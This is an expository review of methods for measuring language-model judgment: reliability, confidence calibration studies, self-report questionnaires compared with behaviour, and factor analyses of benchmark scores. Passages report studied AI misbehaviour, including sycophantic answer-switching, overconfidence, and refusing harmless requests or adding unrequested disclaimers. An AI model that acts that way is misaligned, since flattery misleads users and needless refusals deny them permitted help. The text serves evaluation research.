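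If overconfidence on trivia and overconfidence on law truly correlate at 0.6, and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the evaluator will see a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. Even if both tests measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at only 0.5.

Evaluators can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. This works only if the errors in the two tests are unrelated. The faulty marking program broke that assumption because the same mistake raised Mistral's scores on both question sets. Shared errors make a correlation too high, and evaluators can't detect them from a reliability figure.

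The usual remedy for random noise is a longer test. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain:

New reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Doubling the length of a test with reliability 0.5 raises its reliability to 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the evaluator doubles both tests, the true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.40 instead of 0.30. Doubling them again raises the reliability to 0.80 and the observed correlation to 0.48.

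A long test can give repeatable scores in one setting without showing how a model behaves in others. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,200 scenarios in which a model chooses between two sensible courses of action, such as sorting material into fixed categories or arranging it loosely. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour in four settings: the model decides for itself, advises someone on everyday life, advises on a task, or carries out the task. Within a setting, the profiles of nine models from one half of the scenarios correlated with those from the other half at 0.933, or 0.963 after the Spearman–Brown correction for length. Between settings, a model's profile correlated with itself at only 0.76 on average, and at 0.63 between deciding for itself and the task settings. With reliabilities that high, noise explains almost none of the drop, so the models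 did behave differently in different settings.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ from each other. If ten models are all overconfident by about 10 points, and each score shifts by a point on a second test, their order may change completely. Reliability would then be near zero, even though each score barely changed.

### Changing the answer scale

If a model gets the same prompt twice, with the randomness of its word choice turned off, it will usually give nearly the same reply, so a more useful check is to change something that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed the scale on which models state their confidence. They asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and requested a whole-number confidence after each answer.

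On the usual scale of 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Dai and Wang then tried coarser scales, scales with a higher minimum, and unusual ones such as 3 to 38. On that last scale, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

They emphasise the M-ratio, which for GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 20 and fell to 0.69 on a scale of 60 to 100. But they computed both parts of that ratio from confidence and correctness, the shortcut that led Cacioli to drop the measure. Their meta-d′ values are easier to interpret, because meta-d′ as they calculate it measures how well confidence above a fixed cut-off separates right answers from wrong ones.

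| Model | meta-d′, scale 0–100 | Scale 0–20 | Scale 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.85 |

Every model did best on the scale of 0 to 20 and much worse on the scale of 60 to 100. The scoring may explain part of the drop. Dai and Wang converted all replies to a range of 0 to 1 and used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. A cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to 90 on a scale of 0 to 100 but 96 on a scale of 60 to 100, so a model that gave 95 on both scales would fall below the cut-off on the second even if its confidence had not changed.

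The order of the models barely changed, though. Qwen3-235B moved up one place on one scale and down one on the other, and the rest kept their relative positions. Six models is a small sample, but we would expect this result if the differences between them are real. Scores from different scales shouldn't be compared directly, but a comparison of models on one scale may well hold on another.

### Changing the words, the format or the answer

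Rewording a prompt seems to change a model's stated confidence very little. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and varied only the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". On the two question sets reported in most detail, models' stated confidence in the same answer typically varied by only one or two percentage points across ten such instructions.

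The researchers also checked whether confidence changes when it should. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same. If a model answers "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice, at least one of those answers is wrong, so its confidence in the two should differ. On science questions, the gap in stated confidence between two answers was only about 3 points larger when their meanings differed than when they matched. On questions about lesser-known facts, it was about 7 points larger. When the researchers instead showed the model its answer and used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of confidence, the gap was 18 and 25 points larger, respectively.

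The stated confidence repeated well partly because it hardly moved. It was also badly calibrated on the lesser-known facts, with an expected calibration error of 0.61. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that used each question's difficulty but ignored the answer achieved almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. In an ordinary evaluation, a model's confidence could therefore appear to reflect whether its answers are right when it reflects only how hard the questions are.

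Larger changes in how the evaluator asks for confidence have larger effects. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a percentage, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. Before collecting the data, they set 0.60 as the lowest correlation between formats they would count as agreement. The percentages correlated at 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choice to answer, and the labels correlated at 0.25 with that choice.

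The replies were also inconsistent with each other. The models gave a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 26.8% of those questions. A model with a 90% chance of being right would gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average by answering. Most of the percentages were close together, which limited how strongly they could correlate with anything. That explains some of the low figures, but it's also a reason not to use percentages from these models. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and the correlations concern individual questions, so they don't show whether the formats would rank a varied group of models differently.

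Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found smaller shifts in two more capable models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept 99 trivia answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from 100%. Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, which pushed 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. The timing of the request mattered more. DeepSeek was almost perfectly calibrated when it stated its confidence along with the answer, but underconfident when asked in a second step, with an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 91%.

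The direction of a model's error may be steadier across prompts than its size. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models were overconfident on hard ten-option questions and remained so when a differently built prompt asked for their confidence. For four of the five models, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10. But accuracy on those questions was only 16% to 29%, so almost any model that reports high confidence would be overconfident under both prompts. Easier questions would be a fairer test of whether the direction of error is stable.

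### When a model describes itself

All of these studies compare confidence with correct answers. An easier approach is to give the model a questionnaire about its own habits, as psychologists do with people. These questionnaires often have excellent reliability, but a model can answer consistently without describing its habits accurately.

Most of them use scales written for humans, so when the results fail to match a model's behaviour, the fault might lie in the human concepts. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, removed that excuse by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras kept 100 items and sorted them into five scales:

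- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusal when a request is ambiguous
- boldness, or giving original and confident opinions
- verbosity, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the items in a scale agree, was at least 0.930 for all five. The models' scores also correlated at 0.965 or more between repeated runs.

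Contreras compared these descriptions with behaviour by giving each model 20 everyday prompts five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The human and model ratings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

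Noisy ratings can't explain a figure that low. For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect self-description could have correlated with them at about √0.62 = 0.79. The actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it far more guarded.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Models' self-described verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, which is 71% of the maximum of about 0.56 that the ratings' low reliability (0.31) allowed. But the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Self-described verbosity also had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, so if it tracks anything, it may be unrequested extras rather than length.

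For responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other language models' judgements but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against language-model judges might think it worked. The difference between the two correlations barely reached statistical significance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

The questionnaire's reliability depended on its format. Contreras had written both statements to agree or disagree with and short scenarios with four possible responses, meant to cover the same tendencies. How the models ranked on the statements was unrelated to how they ranked on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07.

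Questionnaire scores may repeat so well because many questionnaires pick up the same response habit. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for humans, on subjects including personality, empathy, values and well-being. The single weighted combination of the 45 scores that captured the most variation between models accounted for 47.1% of it. A questionnaire on empathy and another on mindfulness both had correlations of about 0.94 with this combination, ignoring the sign, even though they are supposed to measure different things.

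Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis then scored nearly 300 of the items for their meaning. Models high on the shared dimension tended to agree more with items that claim an inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with items that present the respondent in a good light. When the researchers told models to answer as a typical human, the models' answers differed less on many items that had separated them before, and those items were closely tied to the shared dimension. So models may differ on an "empathy" scale largely because some claim feelings more readily than others. This explanation is incomplete, since the ratings accounted for only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were linked to the dimension. The researchers also weighted each questionnaire's items to bring out differences between models instead of using its official scoring, so the official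 scores might have less in common.

### One conversation or two

Contreras compared models with one another. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether a given model's self-report goes along with its behaviour as conditions change, and whether it still does when the two take place in separate conversations. They tested 11 models on four tasks:

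- In a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a penalty card. The score is the average number of cards.
- In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- In the task labelled "honesty", the model answers factual questions with a confidence rating, then reviews its answers and rates its confidence again. The scores are the Brier score and the change in confidence.
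- In a text version of the implicit association test, the model pairs social groups with words, and the score shows how far the pairings follow stereotypes.

Before each task, the models rated their attitudes and intentions towards a specific behaviour in that task, such as keeping their confidence calibrated or sticking to their own judgement. These items are based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which intentions to perform a particular act predict that act. The models also completed the Big Five inventory, which measures broad personality traits such as conscientiousness. The researchers never prompted the models to act on their stated intentions.

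In one version, the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, so the model's earlier replies remained in its context. In the other, the task began in a new conversation with the same settings. The table gives the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each version. It also shows how well self-reports matched between the two versions, and how well behaviour did. The self-report is a stated attitude for the confidence task and a stated intention for the others.

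| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations | Self-report with itself | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ("honesty") | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The implicit bias result is negative because models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped pairings. That behaviour was almost the same in both versions. By contrast, filling in a questionnaire about independent judgement changed the sycophancy it was meant to predict. Several models almost never gave way to the other opinion after filling it in, but the same models gave way 75% to 100% of the time in a new conversation.

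Only one of the two versions put a questionnaire before the task, so the correlation of −0.02 in the last column doesn't establish that sycophancy scores are unreliable. Sycophancy might repeat well between two fresh conversations, but to find out, the researchers would have needed to run the separate version twice. The result does show that a sycophancy score from one conversation may not hold in another with different earlier messages, which matters for any test of whether a model changes its mind for good reasons.

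Self-report and behaviour agreed better on the confidence task. If we treat 0.81 and 0.45 as rough reliabilities, the two could have correlated at no more than √(0.81 × 0.45) = 0.60, so 0.53 is close to the maximum. But 0.53 is an average, and the models differed widely. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.95 for Qwen3-235B and 0.97 for LLaMA 3.3, and no higher than 0.15 for seven others. A developer therefore could not assume that the next model's self-reports would match its behaviour.

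The task is labeled "honesty", but it measures how well calibrated a model's confidence is and how that confidence changes on review. It gives the model no reason to misstate what it believes, so a model could do well on it and still lie when a user pressed it to. The result is useful evidence about calibration, though someone who read only that "honesty" stays stable across conversations would draw the wrong conclusion about lying.

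Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to give the models a steadier identity by assigning them characters to play. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the link between self-reports and behaviour rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell to 0.38 for the confidence task.

### Variation within a model and between models

The researchers calculated each correlation in the table separately for each model, then averaged it across the 11 models. They ran every model at three temperatures, with three random seeds and three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and asked about two ways of behaving in each task. That gave about 54 results for each model's correlation. A correlation of 0.67 therefore means that when a model's self-reported attitude to calibrated confidence improved under changed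 conditions, its behaviour usually shifted to match.

A general trait concerns differences between models, and a self-report that predicts behaviour within each model can still rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose model A rates its own care at 3 or 4 and is always better calibrated when the rating is 4, while model B rates itself at 1 or 2 and is always better calibrated when the rating is 2. If B is always better calibrated than A, a buyer who chose the model with the higher self-rating would get the worse-calibrated one.

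Kocielnik and colleagues separately estimated the link across models for the version with a shared conversation. The standardised coefficient was 0.14 for the confidence task (95% interval −0.40 to 0.67) and 0.16 for sycophancy (−0.25 to 0.57). With 11 models, these intervals are too wide to show whether there is a link.

Their data are more informative about whether differences in behaviour between models are stable. In shared conversations, the identity of the model accounted for about 83% of the variation in the main confidence measure, compared with 29% for sycophancy. Much of the difference between models in confidence therefore persisted when the temperature, seed and system prompt changed. The figure for confidence was only 13% in separate conversations with assigned characters, but that analysis used more than 20,000 unaveraged results, so it was far noisier. The confidence results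 all come from one kind of task and don't show that the differences would carry over to another.

### Broad scales predict weakly in people too

Defenders of personality scales can fairly reply that broad traits are poor predictors of particular acts in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues note that such correlations rarely exceed 0.20 in humans, whereas intentions about a specific act correlate with it at about 0.47. In their shared conversations, the best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, and none of those correlations was distinguishable from zero. These are lower than in people, but a scale that predicts little in people could not be expected to predict much in models. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence about the choice of scale than about whether models have lasting tendencies.

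Big Five self-reports matched behavior slightly better when models were compared with one another. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, as psychologists would expect, with a coefficient of 0.63. But this was one of eight pairings of trait and task, and another clear result was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The reply is weaker against Contreras's results, because the language-model judges in that study rated 100 responses from each model. A single act is a noisy measure of any tendency, like a test with one question. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, if one response had a reliability of only 0.1, an average over 100 would have a reliability of 0.92. Self-descriptions still correlated with the judges' ratings at an average of only 0.13. The items were also about specific habits of language models, not broad human traits.

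Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compare models with people more directly in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open models a long and a short questionnaire on values, and another pair on personality. For real users' questions, they also measured how likely each model was to produce responses that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. The long and short questionnaires ranked a model's values and traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. These rankings correlated much less with rankings based on the response probabilities, at 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire answers, however, did help predict which of the same responses they would find closest to their own thinking.

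Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. When they rewrote the items to make the subject less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Their measure of behaviour covers a fixed set of responses, so it only partly captures what a model would write freely. Liu and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with choices in their scenarios and found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points. An evaluator studying how a model handles uncertainty should therefore compare its confidence with its accuracy. The evaluator should use the model's self-description only where it has already matched those results for the same model and task in separate conversations.

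## Using factor analysis on many models at once

Once an evaluator has repeatable scores, the next step is to check whether models that do well on one test of judgment also do well on others. Twenty tests have 190 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one by one. Factor analysis summarises them by inferring a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, that could have produced the correlations. Most researchers who have applied it to language models used ability benchmarks, and they usually found one factor that accounts for most of the differences between models. Anyone who claims to have found a trait of judgment has to show that it is distinct from this general capability factor.

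### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns.

The simplest factor model assumes that a score depends on one shared factor and on something peculiar to the test:

Score on test i = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

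F is the model's position on the factor. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly test i depends on the factor, and eᵢ covers everything else, such as skills that only this test requires, quirks of its format and random noise. If the e terms of different tests are unrelated, two tests can correlate only through F, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore imply these correlations:

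- tests 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- tests 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- tests 2 and 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice the analyst calculates the loadings from the correlations. Here 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the first test's loading, so that loading is 0.8. A squared loading is also the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%.

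Three tests aren't enough to check the one-factor model, because an analyst can nearly always find three loadings that match three positive correlations. A fourth test makes a check possible. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If it correlates with the third at 0.60 instead of 0.30, those two tests share something beyond the factor, which might be a second trait or just an answer format.

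In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates every loading freely. In a confirmatory one, the researcher specifies in advance which tests belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the observed correlations fit that structure. A researcher who claims that four particular tests measure calibration and four others measure honesty should use a confirmatory analysis, preferably one written down before seeing the scores.

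### Choosing the number of factors and checking the fit

Adding factors never makes the fit to the correlations worse, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive dimension captures. With five tests, the eigenvalues add up to five, so an eigenvalue of 1 is one test's worth of variation. An old rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, but random data can also produce eigenvalues that high, especially when there are few models. Parallel analysis corrects for this by shuffling each column of the table many times and keeping only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data.

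*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives an example with nine models and six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep a second factor under the old rule. But 5% of the shuffled tables had a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so the second factor failed parallel analysis.

With two or more factors, the loadings aren't unique. Suppose two mathematics tests and two history tests have the loadings in the middle columns of this table. Rotating the factors, like turning the axes on a map without moving the towns, gives the loadings on the right.

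| Tests | General factor | Mathematics versus history | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mathematics tests | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Two history tests | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Both versions imply a correlation of 0.65 within a subject and 0.33 between subjects, so no data could favour one over the other. Yet the first factor accounts for 75% of the shared variation before rotation and 50% after it. Analysts usually choose a rotation that gives each test a high loading on as few factors as possible, and many let the factors correlate.

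Analysts then check how closely the model reproduces the correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Two measures of the remaining error, RMSEA and SRMR, should be below about 0.10. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) combine a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better. A good fit means that the factors could have produced the correlations, but it doesn't show what the factors are.

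Some researchers use principal component analysis instead, which looks similar but treats all variation as shared, including each test's noise. For the three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first principal component accounts for 66% of the variation, while the factor accounts for 50%, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### What ability benchmarks have in common

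In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation in scores.

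The factor model fit the data poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as the researchers had expected with so few models. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly. Larger models scored higher on all three factors, but models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single ability score would not show this difference, if it is real.

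A much larger sample suggested one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used scores from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The 2024 journal version covers 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the tests correlated positively with each other, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73. In people, mental tests usually correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

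Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities below a general one, as in a leading theory of human intelligence. That model failed, producing impossible negative variances. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. This model fit acceptably (CFI 0.984, RMSEA 0.089), and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Because they revised the model using the same data, its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The finding that one factor dominates is more secure, since it follows from the correlations shown in the table. They leave open whether that factor reflects intelligence or just accumulated training.

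More recent models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

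They also adapted psychological tests for ten models, including a visual puzzle in which the model infers the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the puzzle correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A test can apparently be unrelated to the general factor, though with ten models the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

The three factors in the HELM data are compatible with these results. They correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could account for part of what they share. The number of factors also depends partly on which tests the analyst includes, and HELM has direct tests of next-word prediction, which the other two sets of benchmarks lack.

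### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer asked whether this structure changes as developers find new ways to improve models. The data include 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these models, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation.

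Part of that figure arises because later models do better on everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, the first component's share fell to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Judgment scores need the same check, because honesty and calibration could both improve from year to year for unrelated reasons and still correlate across models.

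Within shorter periods, the first component of a four-benchmark set explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as some developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

The samples are too small to establish a decline. The average correlation was 0.90 in the first of those periods and 0.73 in the second. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 among seven models has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. Parallel analysis never supported a second factor, though it couldn't be run on the last four models. When Krakauer pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component always explained more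 than 90% of the variance.

The evidence for trade-offs between abilities has a different problem. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming.

But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to roughly zero, which makes the remainders for different benchmarks correlate at about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25 on average, even if no ability comes at the expense of another. The differences between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate science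 correlated at −0.80. An analyst who removed a common component from five calibration scores would find similar negative correlations and could easily mistake them for a conflict between kinds of good judgment.

### When a factor stands for model size

A factor analysis uses only test scores, so anything that raises all the scores together will appear as a factor. Model size is one obvious candidate. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The first factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

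Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size as a known variable. It has two steps:

Capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Test score = sum of (loading × capability) + test-specific error

In the first step, size can affect each capability by a different amount, w, and models of equal size can differ through the remainder. In the second step, capabilities affect the scores, but each score also includes error specific to its test. Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. On a two-option test, for example, the transformation stretches differences near 50% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy can reflect a large change in ability.

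The table compares two five-factor models of the transformed scores.

| Measure | Without size | With size | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 | Lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

The factor model that includes size reproduces the correlations slightly less well than the one without it, but does better on the two criteria that weigh fit against complexity. Both fit acceptably, so the choice depends on what the analyst wants from the model.

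In the structured model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But the model that used transformed scores without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. As the mathematics and history example shows, a factor's share can also change greatly with the choice of rotation.

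Model size seems to explain only part of the correlation between tests. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of the same size can also differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which may account for some of the remaining correlation.

Kearns also tested predictions of scores on a new subtask, leaving out each subtask in turn and estimating the language models' capabilities from the other 18. The 80% of language models that scored lowest on the omitted subtask were used to estimate how its scores depended on those capabilities, and that relationship was used to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components, and 3.561 for size alone. If the subtasks had nothing in common but the effect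 of size, scores on the other subtasks should have predicted little better than size did.

The structured model's lead over the rival is much less certain. It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from one subtask, which involved working out when events happened. Without that subtask, the average error would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the rival.

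### Removing ability from judgment scores

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 models and finds that their calibration and honesty scores correlate at 0.56. This looks like good evidence for a broad trait of judgment. But calibration also correlates at 0.8 with general ability, and honesty at 0.7. The partial correlation estimates how closely the two judgment scores would agree among models of equal ability:

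Partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √[(1 − r₁g²) × (1 − r₂g²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two judgment scores, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with ability. The result is

(0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0 / 0.43 = 0

Ability accounts for the whole correlation between the calibration and honesty scores, just as a single factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would. Once the evaluator knows a model's ability, its calibration score doesn't help predict its honesty score. If the two scores had correlated at 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.14 / 0.43 = 0.33, which a trait of judgment might explain.

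Noise in the ability score can make a trait appear where there is none. If the ability score has a reliability of 0.81, the correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 shrink to 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation rises from zero to 0.20. An average over many benchmarks is therefore a better control than any single one. The average should also use different questions from the calibration score, because an unlucky set of questions would otherwise affect both scores.

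Controlling for ability can also hide part of the trait. A model that detects its own uncertainty may check its work and so solve more problems, which would make good judgment one cause of high ability scores. A partial correlation of zero therefore means that the two scores provide no evidence of a trait beyond ability, but it doesn't show that no such trait exists.

### Too few models and too many relatives

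With 40 models, a partial correlation of zero has a 95% interval of about −0.32 to 0.32. Narrowing that to ±0.10 would take nearly 400 models that are independent of one another.

A few models can strongly affect the results of a factor analysis. In the HELM data, two of the 29 models produce 78% of the variation in scores on the factor that Burnell and colleagues called reasoning. These two scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next best scored 1.04. They are text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, successive versions of one OpenAI model. The factor therefore mostly separates this pair from the other 27 models, and anything else the pair did unusually well would have correlated with it.

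Large leaderboards have many more models, but most are fine-tunes, which are copies of a base model trained a little further. Suppose 50 fine-tunes of base model A average 70 points on both a calibration test and an honesty test, and 50 fine-tunes of base model B average 50 on both. Within each family, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all 100 models, the correlation is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80, where 100 is the variance between families and 25 is the variance within them. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two base models.

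Ilić and Gignac filtered near-duplicates out of a set of 3,862 models. They first removed models with nearly identical results. Then, among models with the same number of parameters, they removed those whose names were too similar, which left 591. Their findings were much the same in two larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates probably didn't create the general factor.

But comparing names misses fine-tunes of the same base model that have very different names. The median model in the sample has 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B, a popular base for fine-tuning, so many of the 591 may well be based on it. An evaluator can account for shared base models more directly by calculating correlations within each family, repeating the analysis with one family left out at a time, and resampling whole families instead of single models when estimating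 intervals.

Even a set of unrelated models isn't a random sample. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes far faster than a human population. A factor found among one year's models may not distinguish between models released the next year.

### Ceilings and the names of factors

A test on which almost every model scores 98% has low reliability, so it will correlate weakly with every other test. This could explain part of the decline that Krakauer reported, since strong models were approaching the maximum on several benchmarks. A judgment test with this problem would look independent of ability, and someone could mistake that for evidence that judgment is a separate trait.

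Differences in difficulty can also produce extra factors. Easy tests mainly separate weak models from the rest, while hard tests separate the strongest. Tests of similar difficulty therefore correlate best with each other, even if all the tests require the same skill. The three main factors in the structured capabilities model may partly reflect this. Scores on the first factor begin to rise among small models, and its highest loadings are on counting and simple parsing. The third appears mainly in the largest models and has high loadings on tasks with many steps. Kearns treats the factors as different capabilities. Transforming the scores should reduce the effect of difficulty, but one ability measured at three levels of difficulty might still produce a similar pattern.

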